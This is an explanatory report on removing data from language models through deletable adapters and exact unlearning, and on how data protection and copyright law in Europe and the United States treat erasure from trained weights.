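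The influence is more indirect in FlexOlmo's optional router tuning, which uses public documents that resemble the owners' data. To find them, Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier for each owner on 250,000 of the owner's documents and 250,000 public ones. They mixed the documents selected for all the owners with general public text and tuned every row of the router on the result, including the public model's row. Deleting a departing owner's row therefore doesn't undo the changes to the other rows that came from tuning on the documents selected for that owner.

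These rows might reveal something about the subjects the owner's data covered, though they are very unlikely to contain its sentences. An operator who wants exact removal can skip the tuning and accept slightly lower scores. An operator who does tune can return to the untuned rows and repeat the tuning without the departed owner's selection. The original tuning used 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what each expert trained on. It changed only about a million parameters, but every token had to pass through the full model.

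### Models and data made from the system's output

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), because the student takes less computation to run. If the teacher combines several adapters, the answers the student learns to imitate may depend on all of them. Deleting an adapter from the teacher does not remove any influence that adapter had on the student.

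Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, studied this problem in SISA, which trains a separate copy of a model on each shard of the training data. If every part of the student learns from the combined answers of all the teacher's parts, a single deletion from the teacher's data requires retraining the whole student, even if the student is also divided into shards.

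Their method, PURGE, assigns each part of the teacher to only one part of the student. If a student part has several teachers, they join one at a time. The first labels the first portion of the student's data, the first two together label the second portion, and so on. When someone withdraws an example from the third teacher's data, the developer retrains that teacher and regenerates the labels from the third portion onwards. The developer then loads the student part's checkpoint from before the third portion and repeats the training from there.

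With N student parts, c teachers for each part and r slices in each portion of data, retraining the student is faster than retraining all its parts by a factor of

N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3).

With 32 teachers and 32 student parts, c is 1 and the factor is 32. With 8 student parts and one slice per portion, c is 4 and the factor is about 10.7. The fraction can't exceed 1.5, so most of the saving comes from dividing the student into more parts.

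In tests on images, PURGE was about as accurate as having every student part learn from the whole teacher. With 32 teachers and 32 student parts, PURGE scored 97.16% on handwritten digits and 83.09% on house numbers, compared with 97.08% and 83.44% for the other method. On a harder set with 100 categories, both methods scored about 26% to 27%, and the teacher scored only 30.5%. Quan and colleagues did not test language models. Each query would also have to run through all the student's parts, which removes much of the reason for making a smaller model.

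Synthetic text causes a similar problem. FlexOlmo's Reddit dataset consists of exam-style questions and answers that Shi and colleagues generated from posts and comments using GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. In a test on another model, training on text rewritten this way instead of the original posts raised the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, from 62% to 66%. If someone later asks for their post to be removed, a search for its wording may find nothing, because the question made from it uses different words. The developer would need a record linking each question to its source.

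A new adapter trained on text generated by a system of adapters can also pick up content from any adapter that was active when the text was generated. Operators can avoid this by generating training text with the base model alone, but the new model then learns nothing from the adapters. Otherwise, they have to record which adapters were active for each text and retrain any later model that was trained on text from a removed adapter.

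### Files that outlast the adapter

Operators copy adapter files, so backups, saved checkpoints and cached versions may survive when someone deletes the file in use. In SISA with 50 slices, an example in slice 4 influences the 47 checkpoints saved from that point on. Retraining produces clean replacements, but the developer still has to delete the old checkpoints, including any backups. The original documents may also survive in training snapshots and in logs of the model's answers.

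To find these copies, an operator needs lineage records, which connect each piece of raw data to the models trained on it. tianpan.co's *Right-to-Erasure Meets Fine-Tuning*, a practical guide for engineers, describes a chain with six links. Each raw record keeps a customer identifier, and the operator can look up which training snapshots contain that customer's data. The operator also records the version of the software that prepared the text. The record for each checkpoint lists its snapshot and software version, the record for each adapter lists its checkpoint, and the log entry for each answer lists the adapter that produced it. With this chain, a team can find the affected adapters in an afternoon.

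Keeping these records takes work at every stage of training, and a team has to start before the first request arrives. The guide warns that teams often put this off because no customer has asked yet. They may then find that their own software changed the customer identifiers while preparing the data, so nobody can match the training data to the customer database.

Lineage records can't recover copies that have left the operator's control. The Allen Institute published FlexOlmo's weights for anyone to download. If a data owner withdrew from a model released this way, the developers could remove that owner's expert from their own version, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have the expert.

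### Undoing a merge

Operators have practical reasons to merge adapters into the base model. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) points out that each separate adapter takes memory and that choosing among them delays each answer. Subtracting a merged adapter restores the original weights, except for rounding errors.

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Just above 1.0, the next number it can store is 1.0078. Just below 1.0, the next is 0.9961. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003:

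- Merging gives 1.003. The nearest available number is 1.0, so the stored weight doesn't change.
- Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997. The nearest available number is 0.9961, so the operator stores that.

The weight has ended up 0.0039 away from its original value, a larger change than the adapter was supposed to make. The merge itself left the weight unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the attempt to undo it. Most weights in a language model are much smaller than 1, but the gaps between available numbers shrink roughly in proportion, so the same thing can happen whenever an adapter's change is small compared with the weight.

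These errors are probably too small to make the model recite anything. But they depend on the deleted adapter's values, so the result is not exactly the original base model. Anyone with a clean copy of the base model could find the differences by comparing the two.

Keeping a clean copy of the base model avoids the problem. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the copy takes 16 gigabytes in bfloat16, and one copy is enough however many adapters the operator has merged. An operator could also merge and subtract adapters in a 32-bit format and round to bfloat16 only at the end. This would restore nearly all the original values, but the merged model would take twice as much space.

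Subtraction doesn't work if the operator has trained the merged model further. Each later update depended on weights that included the adapter, so subtracting BA would leave its indirect influence in place. The operator would have to return to the clean base model and repeat the later training without the adapter.

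## What data protection law counts as erasure

The GDPR gives people a right to erasure but does not define erasure. It doesn't mention weights or unlearning, and it sets no reference model for an operator to match. The rounding error left by subtracting an adapter might therefore not matter legally, but a copy of the training data that the operator forgot to delete would matter. What an operator has to delete depends on whether the person has grounds for the request and on whether the model contains personal data at all.

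### When a person can demand erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must erase someone's data without undue delay on any of these grounds:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
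- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- The controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

The controller may refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty, a public task, public health or legal claims. It may also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving or research. It normally has one month to respond, and can take two more for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person about the extension within the first month.

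Private developers often rely on legitimate interest, not consent, when they train on personal data. A person who wants their data erased from a model then has to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer can refuse if it has compelling reasons, even where erasure is technically easy.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, distinguishes between deleting data from a training set and deleting it from a model. Under its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), people can exercise their rights over the training set and, unless the model is anonymous, over the model too. The CNIL advises companies to tell people which of the two their response to a request covers, since a company may remove someone's messages from its dataset and leave the trained model unchanged.

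### The argument that weights contain no personal data

Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model contains none, nobody can demand erasure from it. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the position that language models contain no personal data. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called this finding controversial.

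The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) explains that a tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to her. Training then records, as numbers, how such fragments relate in different contexts. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something belonging to one. The authority argues that the relationship between "Mü" and "ller", by contrast, reflects only a pattern in the language.

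It accepts that people have extracted training text from models, but doubts that this makes the weights personal data, because the court disregards methods of identification that are illegal or require disproportionate effort. An extraction attack takes expertise and time, the attacker needs the original data to confirm the result, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal.

On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful. Presumably an operator could also keep an adapter after an erasure request, provided the system did not disclose the person's data.

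The argument that individual tokens don't refer to anyone is weak, because it would apply equally to the letters in a text file, which together can give someone's name and address. Carlini and colleagues recovered names and addresses from GPT-2. The argument about the effort of extraction holds better for outsiders than for the operator, who has the weights and often the training data, and can run an extraction test without breaking into anything.

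Authorities have disagreed on whether a trained model contains personal data. The Hamburg authority cites its Danish counterpart, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. The authority in Baden-Wuerttemberg, another German state, accepted in an October 2024 paper that people may be identifiable from data encoded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

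### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at Ireland's request. The opinion rejects any general rule that a trained model is anonymous. Information can relate to a person even in encoded form, and training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. National authorities still decide each case, but the EDPB expects them to take the utmost account of its opinion.

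A model designed to provide personal data from its training set, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if both of these are true for every person in the training data:

- The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

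The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It considers cost, time, available technology, any additional information an attacker could obtain, and the chance that the model will leak. A published model may therefore need more rigorous testing than one that only employees can access. The EDPB does not specify how low a likelihood must be to count as insignificant.

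An output filter can help prevent extraction through queries, but not extraction by someone who has the weights. The EDPB warns that withstanding an attack is evidence only that a model resists that attack. The controller must document why its model is anonymous, and if an authority finds the documents inadequate, it can conclude that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

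If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order must be proportionate, given the risk, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and the feasibility of the remedy. The authority may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

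Such orders can go much further than an individual's request, since Article 17 entitles people to have only their own data erased. A modular design might limit the damage to the developer. If all the unlawfully used data was used to train a single adapter and nothing else, an authority would have little reason to order the developer to delete the base model.

### Whether data can be deleted from a trained model

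The EDPB returned to the subject on 7 July 2026, when it adopted two sets of draft guidelines. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private organisations that collect training data from the internet. The EDPB took comments on this draft until 30 October.

Privacy World's commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) says the EDPB acknowledges that what a model has learned cannot today be easily unlearned. That is accurate only with the word "easily". The draft states that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training, but it does not state that deletion is impossible, and elsewhere it treats retraining as an available option.

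The sentence also appears in a passage about harm to the people whose data developers scrape. A developer relying on legitimate interest has to weigh its own interest against the interests of those people, and the difficulty of deletion counts in their favor. The EDPB is therefore giving developers a reason to collect less data, or to build models from which they can remove it, and is not excusing them from erasure.

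The draft's most detailed advice on trained models concerns special categories of data, such as health or political opinions, that a developer collects unintentionally. The developer should delete such data from its datasets as soon as it discovers the data, or when someone makes a plausible request. It should also test the model's resistance to extraction and filter the model's output. If the system still produces such data, the developer should respond immediately, for example by strengthening the filter or restricting certain prompts.

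In the longer term, the EDPB expects the developer to consider unlearning or something equally effective. It adds that unlearning algorithms may be an alternative to filters or retraining if they can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data, which it evidently doesn't think current algorithms can do. It doesn't mention removable modules, some of which already guarantee the deletion of data confined to them.

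These guidelines don't cover data that an organisation already holds about its own customers, though the GDPR still applies to that data. A company training an adapter on support messages therefore needs other guidance.

### Comparing results with and without a person's data

The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), updates the general test for anonymous data. Data pass if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information about the same person, or use the data to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but deciding that requires further analysis.

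An inference counts as meaningful only if it relies on the data in question, could affect the person's rights or interests, and could not come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. To check whether an inference relies on the data, the EDPB prefers to trace how someone reached it. For opaque systems, it suggests comparing A(D) with A(D′), where D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without any data relating to John Smith, and A is the process applied to each. If an inference about Smith works equally well from both, it does not depend on his data.

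For a language model, A is the training process and A(D′) is a reference model. The EDPB's standard is therefore much the same as the one used in research on exact unlearning, though it serves a different purpose. If an operator produces the model that training on D′ would have produced, nothing anyone infers from it can depend on Smith's data.

This also helps with Bogen and colleagues' example, in which a model infers someone's illness from the records of similar people. Under the draft, the inference would not make the model personal data about them, because it comes from general patterns. The statement that the person is ill would still be personal data, and an operator whose system produced it would have to comply with the GDPR.

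D′ excludes all data relating to Smith, including a neighbour's post about him or an employee's reply that repeats his address, so a developer cannot build it by removing only the documents Smith wrote. It may therefore be smaller than the dataset left after a developer deletes a listed forget set.

Personal adapters are easier to classify. The EDPB considers that information relates to a person if someone uses it to evaluate, treat or influence that person in a particular way. An adapter stored under a user's account to change how the system answers that user probably meets this definition, even if nobody can extract a sentence from it.

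Data can also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Outsiders who can only query an adapter may have no realistic way to identify anyone, while its operator can compare the output with the original messages. Showing that outsiders couldn't identify anyone therefore doesn't release the operator from its own duties.

The EDPB states that it gives no guidance on whether anonymisation satisfies a law that requires erasure. Austria's data protection authority accepted anonymisation as a form of erasure in 2018, in a case about an insurer's customer records. That decision does not settle whether the authority would accept anonymisation of a model, where anonymity is much harder to establish.

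### Retraining, filters and cost

The CNIL advises that retraining is the most effective response to a request, and it allows a developer to retrain periodically and handle several requests together. If the developer can't retrain within the one-month limit or its two-month extension, it may use filters until the next training run. Filters may also replace retraining that would be disproportionate, but the developer must show that they are effective and that users can't bypass them.

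The CNIL prefers general filters that detect personal data over a blacklist of people who have asked for erasure. A blacklist changes the pattern of a system's answers, which may help outsiders work out who is on it. The CNIL is also helping to build a software library for assessing whether a model processes personal data.

Two of the CNIL's examples show how much cost matters. In one, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model trained on many public sources. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining costs so much. In the other, a customer finds that a model made for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of their claim, and the developer must in principle propose a way to respond to the request. The CNIL also weighs the sensitivity of the data, and warns that as techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

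Not everyone accepts cost as a valid reason to refuse. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the CNIL's position with that of Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, three legal and technical researchers who argued in 2023 that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method had a proven guarantee. Their premise was too broad even then, because SISA already offered one, but it holds for most models already in service, whose developers did not train them in shards.

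Removable modules weaken a developer's defence that retraining would be disproportionate. A company can plausibly argue this if retraining its base model would take months of computing time, but not if it can retrain an adapter overnight. In the latter case, it would also struggle to justify a filter as a permanent substitute for retraining.

### Correction and copies further down the chain

Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that developers do not yet have the technical means to meet many of the GDPR's requirements. One obstacle is finding a person's data. A model may not have memorised a record in its training set, and it may produce false statements that the training set never contained, so a developer has to examine the model as well as the data. The researchers fear that companies will exploit this difficulty by claiming that they can't identify anyone in their models.

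They trace part of the problem to Article 11, which they read as prohibiting companies from collecting extra information just to identify someone. In the EDPB's reading, companies are not obliged to collect such information, but the person can supply it. The CNIL suggests, for example, that people send the prompts that made a model reveal their data.

Correction can be harder than erasure. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A developer can fix a wrong date of birth in a training record and retrain the model. But if a model invents a criminal conviction, there may be no faulty record to correct, and filtering the false statement from its output may work better than changing the weights. Removing an adapter helps only if that adapter caused the error.

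The "models in the dark" are copies and derivatives that other organisations build from a model, often without the original developer knowing. Each may contain the same personal data. The developer's duties depend on how it distributed the original:

- If it offers the model only as an online service, it has to update its own copy.
- If it gave the model to particular recipients, Article 19 requires it to tell them about the erasure or correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
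- If it published the model, Article 17 requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request. There is no matching duty for corrections.

Meta's Llama models had more than a billion downloads by March 2025, so contacting every recipient would be practically impossible. An update also doesn't repair models that others have already derived from the old version. Grasshoff and colleagues note that someone who can query a model before and after a removal may learn about the deleted data from the difference. An operator who replaces an adapter should therefore avoid leaving the old version available.

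### Model deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to destroy models as a penalty for misusing data. In 2021, it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models built from facial images of its customers.

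These orders cover whole models, not one person's influence on a model. An operator that had used the misused data only to train a separate adapter could argue that it had to destroy only the adapter. The argument would fail if the operator had merged the adapter into its main model. Because all three companies settled, no court decided how far the remedy extends. The orders bind only the companies involved (Everalbum's lasts for 20 years), and the FTC has no general rule that lets an individual demand that a model be deleted.

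California's privacy law gives consumers the right to ask the businesses it covers to delete personal information collected from them. Since 1 January 2025, an amendment known as AB 1008 has made clear that personal information under the law can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information." A business has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. As in Europe, there are exceptions, including for legal obligations and some internal uses.

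The Californian right is narrower than the European one in some ways. It covers only information that the business collected from the consumer, so it would include support messages but not posts scraped from elsewhere. The state's regulations also let a business deidentify or aggregate the information instead of deleting it, and postpone deletion from backups until it next uses them.

California's amendment doesn't explain how to delete information from a model. Its definition depends on what a system can output, so a business might argue that a system with a reliable filter falls outside it. That argument wouldn't work under the EDPB's test, which also covers direct extraction from the weights. Neither California's privacy agency nor a court appears to have ruled on the argument.

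### A customer who asks for erasure

Suppose a customer of a European broadband company has sent sixteen support messages, each containing her eight-digit account number. The company trained one adapter on messages from 5,000 customers and runs it unmerged on another developer's open-weight base model. The customer closes her account and asks the company to erase her data.

If the company relied on her consent to train the adapter, she can withdraw it. If it relied on legitimate interest, she can object, and the company would need a compelling reason to continue. A dispute over her last bill might justify keeping some of the messages as evidence, but not continuing to train on them. The company can't plausibly claim that it is unable to find her messages, since they carry her account number.

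The company must also decide whether the adapter contains her personal data. Tan and colleagues' measurements suggest that it could. When an eight-digit number was repeated in sixteen records, their adapter stored enough of it to leave only about six equally likely candidates, compared with about 4 million for a number that appeared once. An authority could hardly call a one-in-six chance insignificant. The EDPB's test has to hold for every person in the training data, so one such customer would prevent the adapter from being anonymous.

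The company can immediately stop loading the adapter and train a new one without the customer's messages. If it needs the old adapter in the meantime, the CNIL's guidance might allow it to use a filter until retraining finishes, ideally within a month. Once the company has deleted every copy of the old adapter, its chatbot will contain nothing learned from her messages, as long as no other component learned from them. This amounts to the remedy the CNIL considers most effective, but her data may remain in several other places.

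| Where her data may remain | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|
| Support system and account records | Erase them, except where an exception applies |
| Training snapshots and test sets | Remove her messages before retraining |
| Logs of the chatbot's conversations | Find and erase her questions and any answers that reveal her data |
| Backups and merged or cached adapters | Delete them, or prevent anyone from restoring her data |
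| Router | Remove any samples from her messages and refit it |
| Messages from other customers or staff | Find passages about her, which would otherwise enter the new adapter |
| Base model | Treat this as a separate question, since deleting the adapter leaves it unchanged |

The company must also pass the request on to any contractor that stores the data or runs the adapter, and to any other organisation that received the data.

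The base model could contain personal data about her from a different source, such as posts in a public forum. She can ask its developer to erase that data. The broadband company may also have responsibilities, because the EDPB expects organisations that deploy someone else's model to check, in proportion to the risk, that the developer didn't train it on personal data unlawfully.

No authority appears to have ruled on an erasure request involving an adapter, so several questions are open, including how small a trace of someone's data can remain. If one of the requester's messages were left among the router's samples, it would probably reveal nothing about her. Under the EDPB's with-and-without comparison, that would suggest the router contains no personal data about her. A strict reading of erasure might still require the company to refit the router without that message.

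Another question is whether the company could alter the existing adapter with an approximate unlearning method instead of retraining it. The CNIL's emphasis on proportionality leaves some room for this, but the company would have to explain why it chose a method that doesn't guarantee removal when it could afford exact removal by retraining.

It is also unclear whether the company should have trained one adapter on 5,000 people's messages. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start, taking account of cost and the state of the art. An authority could decide that this means training each adapter on fewer customers' messages, so that one customer's request affects fewer people. But an adapter for each customer would have little text to learn from, and would gather what the company knows about that person in a single file.

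## Whether copyright law treats a model as a copy

Copyright gives a songwriter or publisher control over copying, but no equivalent of the broadband customer's right to erasure. A demand to remove a work from a model's weights therefore depends on whether the weights count as a copy of it. If they do, a developer who stores the model without permission is infringing copyright even if no user ever sees the work, and the owner can ask a court to stop the infringement. If they don't, the owner can still object to the copies the developer made when collecting training data, and to any output that reproduces the work. But the developer might be able to block that output with a filter and leave the weights unchanged.

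Courts in London and Munich reached different results a week apart in November 2025, and the Munich court repeated its view in July 2026.

### Nine song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers in Germany, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word.

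On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claim against OpenAI. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it output them to a user. CMS, a law firm, reports that the court considered it enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics, even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. Hamburg's data protection authority had reasoned the opposite way about personal data.

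OpenAI relied on the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. The court accepted that the exception covered assembling the training data, but not training the model. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the users' prompts were simple.

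The court prohibited further infringement, ordered OpenAI to provide information, and held it liable for damages. It dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

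Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the court for accepting selected screenshots as proof of storage and then drawing broad conclusions about training. The second criticism is stronger. A model is very unlikely to produce long stretches of a distinctive lyric by chance, so even selected examples are good evidence that it memorised those nine songs. But they are weak evidence that it memorised the many other works in its training data, which it may have barely retained.

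### Six songs in Suno's music generator

The same court ruled on 31 July 2026 against Suno, an American company whose model generates complete songs. The case concerned six works, among them "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, GEMA's staff and lawyers tested the model by entering a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Any resemblance in the music therefore had to come from the model. They needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 to get "Big in Japan". The other four songs took between 4 and 14.

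The judges themselves compared the outputs with the originals, refusing Suno's requests for expert evidence, and inferred that the model had memorised all six works. Suno's system divides recordings into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discards some detail. The court compared this with MP3 and JPEG, which shrink sound and image files by discarding detail. An MP3 of a song is still a copy, although it doesn't contain the original recording exactly.

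One objection to treating Suno's model as a copy is that it needed up to 176 attempts to reproduce a song, whereas an MP3 plays the same song every time. The court answered that the model always computes the same probabilities from the same input and internal state, and that a separate procedure then selects from them at random. This explains how a model could store a work even though its outputs vary, but it doesn't show that any particular work is stored, because a model also computes fixed probabilities for songs it has never encountered. The model gives a memorised song a much higher probability than guessing could explain.

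The court found that the copying took place partly in Germany because Suno kept its model on servers there to reach German users. It also found that the text and data mining exception didn't apply, because keeping a work in the model's parameters served no further analysis and because Suno had no lawful access to the recordings, which it took from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier.

The court also ruled on training that took place in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the ruling the first European decision to hold that training entirely outside the EU can lead to liability under German copyright law. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, only collecting societies can use this route to bring claims in a German court over acts in the United States.

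Suno must stop four things:

- reproducing the six works for training in the United States
- storing them in the model as parameters or other data structures
- offering that model in Germany
- distributing arrangements of the works.

Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. It must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages for the period since 1 July 2023, though only for three of the works and the chorus of a fourth. Suno could still appeal the judgment, but GEMA could enforce each of the four prohibitions in the meantime by providing security of €150,000.

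An output filter would not satisfy the second prohibition, because the works would still be in the parameters. Suno would have to retrain the model, find a convincing way to remove the songs, or withdraw the model. However, the court wrote, "Not all models memorize their training data," and it did not hold that every model is a copy of everything it learned from.

### Getty's photographs in Stable Diffusion

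Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its claims about training during the trial, accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped its copyright claims about the model's outputs. The main remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy.

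Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy even if they contained none of its photographs. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty said that training the model there would have involved copying its photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a set of weights. But she reasoned that an infringing copy still had to be a copy, and found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of the patterns and features the model had learned.

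The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting this one. The two courts describe models very differently, but they decided cases with different evidence. GEMA produced recognisable songs and asked the court to infer that the model had stored them. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge explaining that Getty believed it did not need to show that the weights contained a reproduction. An English court could therefore apply her rule and still find that a language model's weights were a copy if the model had memorised most of a novel.

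The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty's argument succeeded, how a developer made a model would matter more than what the model contained. Suppressing or approximately unlearning the photographs would not help Stability, because it would still have made the weights by copying the photographs. Retraining without the photographs would help, as would deleting an adapter trained on them if the base model had never learned from them.

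Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a win for Getty might have limited practical effect. Stability distributed the weights in the United Kingdom only for the downloadable version of its model. The online version ran on servers abroad, so Stability had not imported that copy and could presumably keep offering it.

### What the EU's highest court has been asked

The EU's Court of Justice could settle part of the disagreement for all member states. Its first case on generative AI is Like Company v Google. A Hungarian publisher sued under an EU right over the online use of press publications after Google's Gemini chatbot summarised a story from the publisher's website. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both the chatbot's answers and the use of articles for training.

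As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) appears not to have ruled in the case about Google's Gemini and a publisher's articles. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court a non-binding opinion, recommending that it decline to answer the questions about training (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He said that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" covered by the publisher's right.

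Advocate General Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that publishers can opt out of the exception. Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

If the judges take his advice, the case will not decide whether a trained model is a copy. His view of training is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's, but a court could partly reconcile the two. The text and data mining exception allows people to keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, so a court could allow a developer to train on a song but object to the song remaining in the finished model. Removal would then be the natural remedy, since the training was lawful.

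### Destruction orders in the United States

Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court can order the destruction or other reasonable disposal of copies made or used in violation of a copyright owner's rights. It can do the same for articles that could be used to reproduce those copies, such as moulds, master recordings and film negatives.

A court might be able to order the destruction of a model's weights on either of two grounds. If the weights contain a memorised novel, the copyright owner could call them a copy. If they don't, but the model produces infringing text, the owner could argue that they are a means of making copies, like a printing plate. Either way, the owner first has to prove infringement, and the judge can choose a less drastic remedy. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of models and training sets that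 incorporate its articles.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper find little guidance in the statute or earlier cases on whether a model contains copies of works. They predict American courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this result unsatisfying and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

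Their test could give a different answer for each book and each way of offering a model. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised much more of *The Da Vinci Code* than a user could realistically extract. A court would have to decide whether to count all the memorised text, only the part a user could extract, or only what came out after a few tries. A developer might also argue that a reliable filter makes extraction difficult and that its private model therefore contains no copy, though that argument would not work for published weights.

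No American court appears to have ordered a company to destroy a generative model's weights for copyright infringement. In June 2025, federal judges in California found in separate cases that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, an American exception that allows some unlicensed copying. The judge in Anthropic's case did not extend this to the company's library of pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy its models, whereas the Federal Trade Commission's orders in privacy cases have covered trained weights.

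Warner Music Group and Suno went further in a settlement announced in November 2025, under which Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Retiring a model takes its trained weights out of service, but the company can still keep the files. The agreement replaces whole models and does not require Suno to unlearn particular songs. Sony's AI researchers have studied unlearning as a way to estimate which recordings contributed to a generated piece, so that artists could receive credit. This use measures a song's influence without removing it from the model offered to users.

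### What deleting an adapter would achieve

If Suno had trained a single adapter on the six songs and used them nowhere else, deleting that adapter would satisfy some of the Munich court's orders better than others.

| What Suno must stop | Effect of deleting the adapter |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the songs for training | None on its own, since Suno could still train another model on them |
| Storing the songs in the model | Compliance, if Suno also deletes merged copies and backups |
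| Offering that model in Germany | Probably compliance, since the model would no longer contain the songs |
| Distributing arrangements of the songs | Compliance, unless another part of the model can still generate recognisable versions |

Unloading the adapter would not be enough on the Munich court's reasoning, because the adapter's file would still contain the songs. If Suno argued that the adapter can't generate music without the base model, a court that accepted the comparison with an MP3 would probably reject that defence, because an MP3 is also useless without software to play it.

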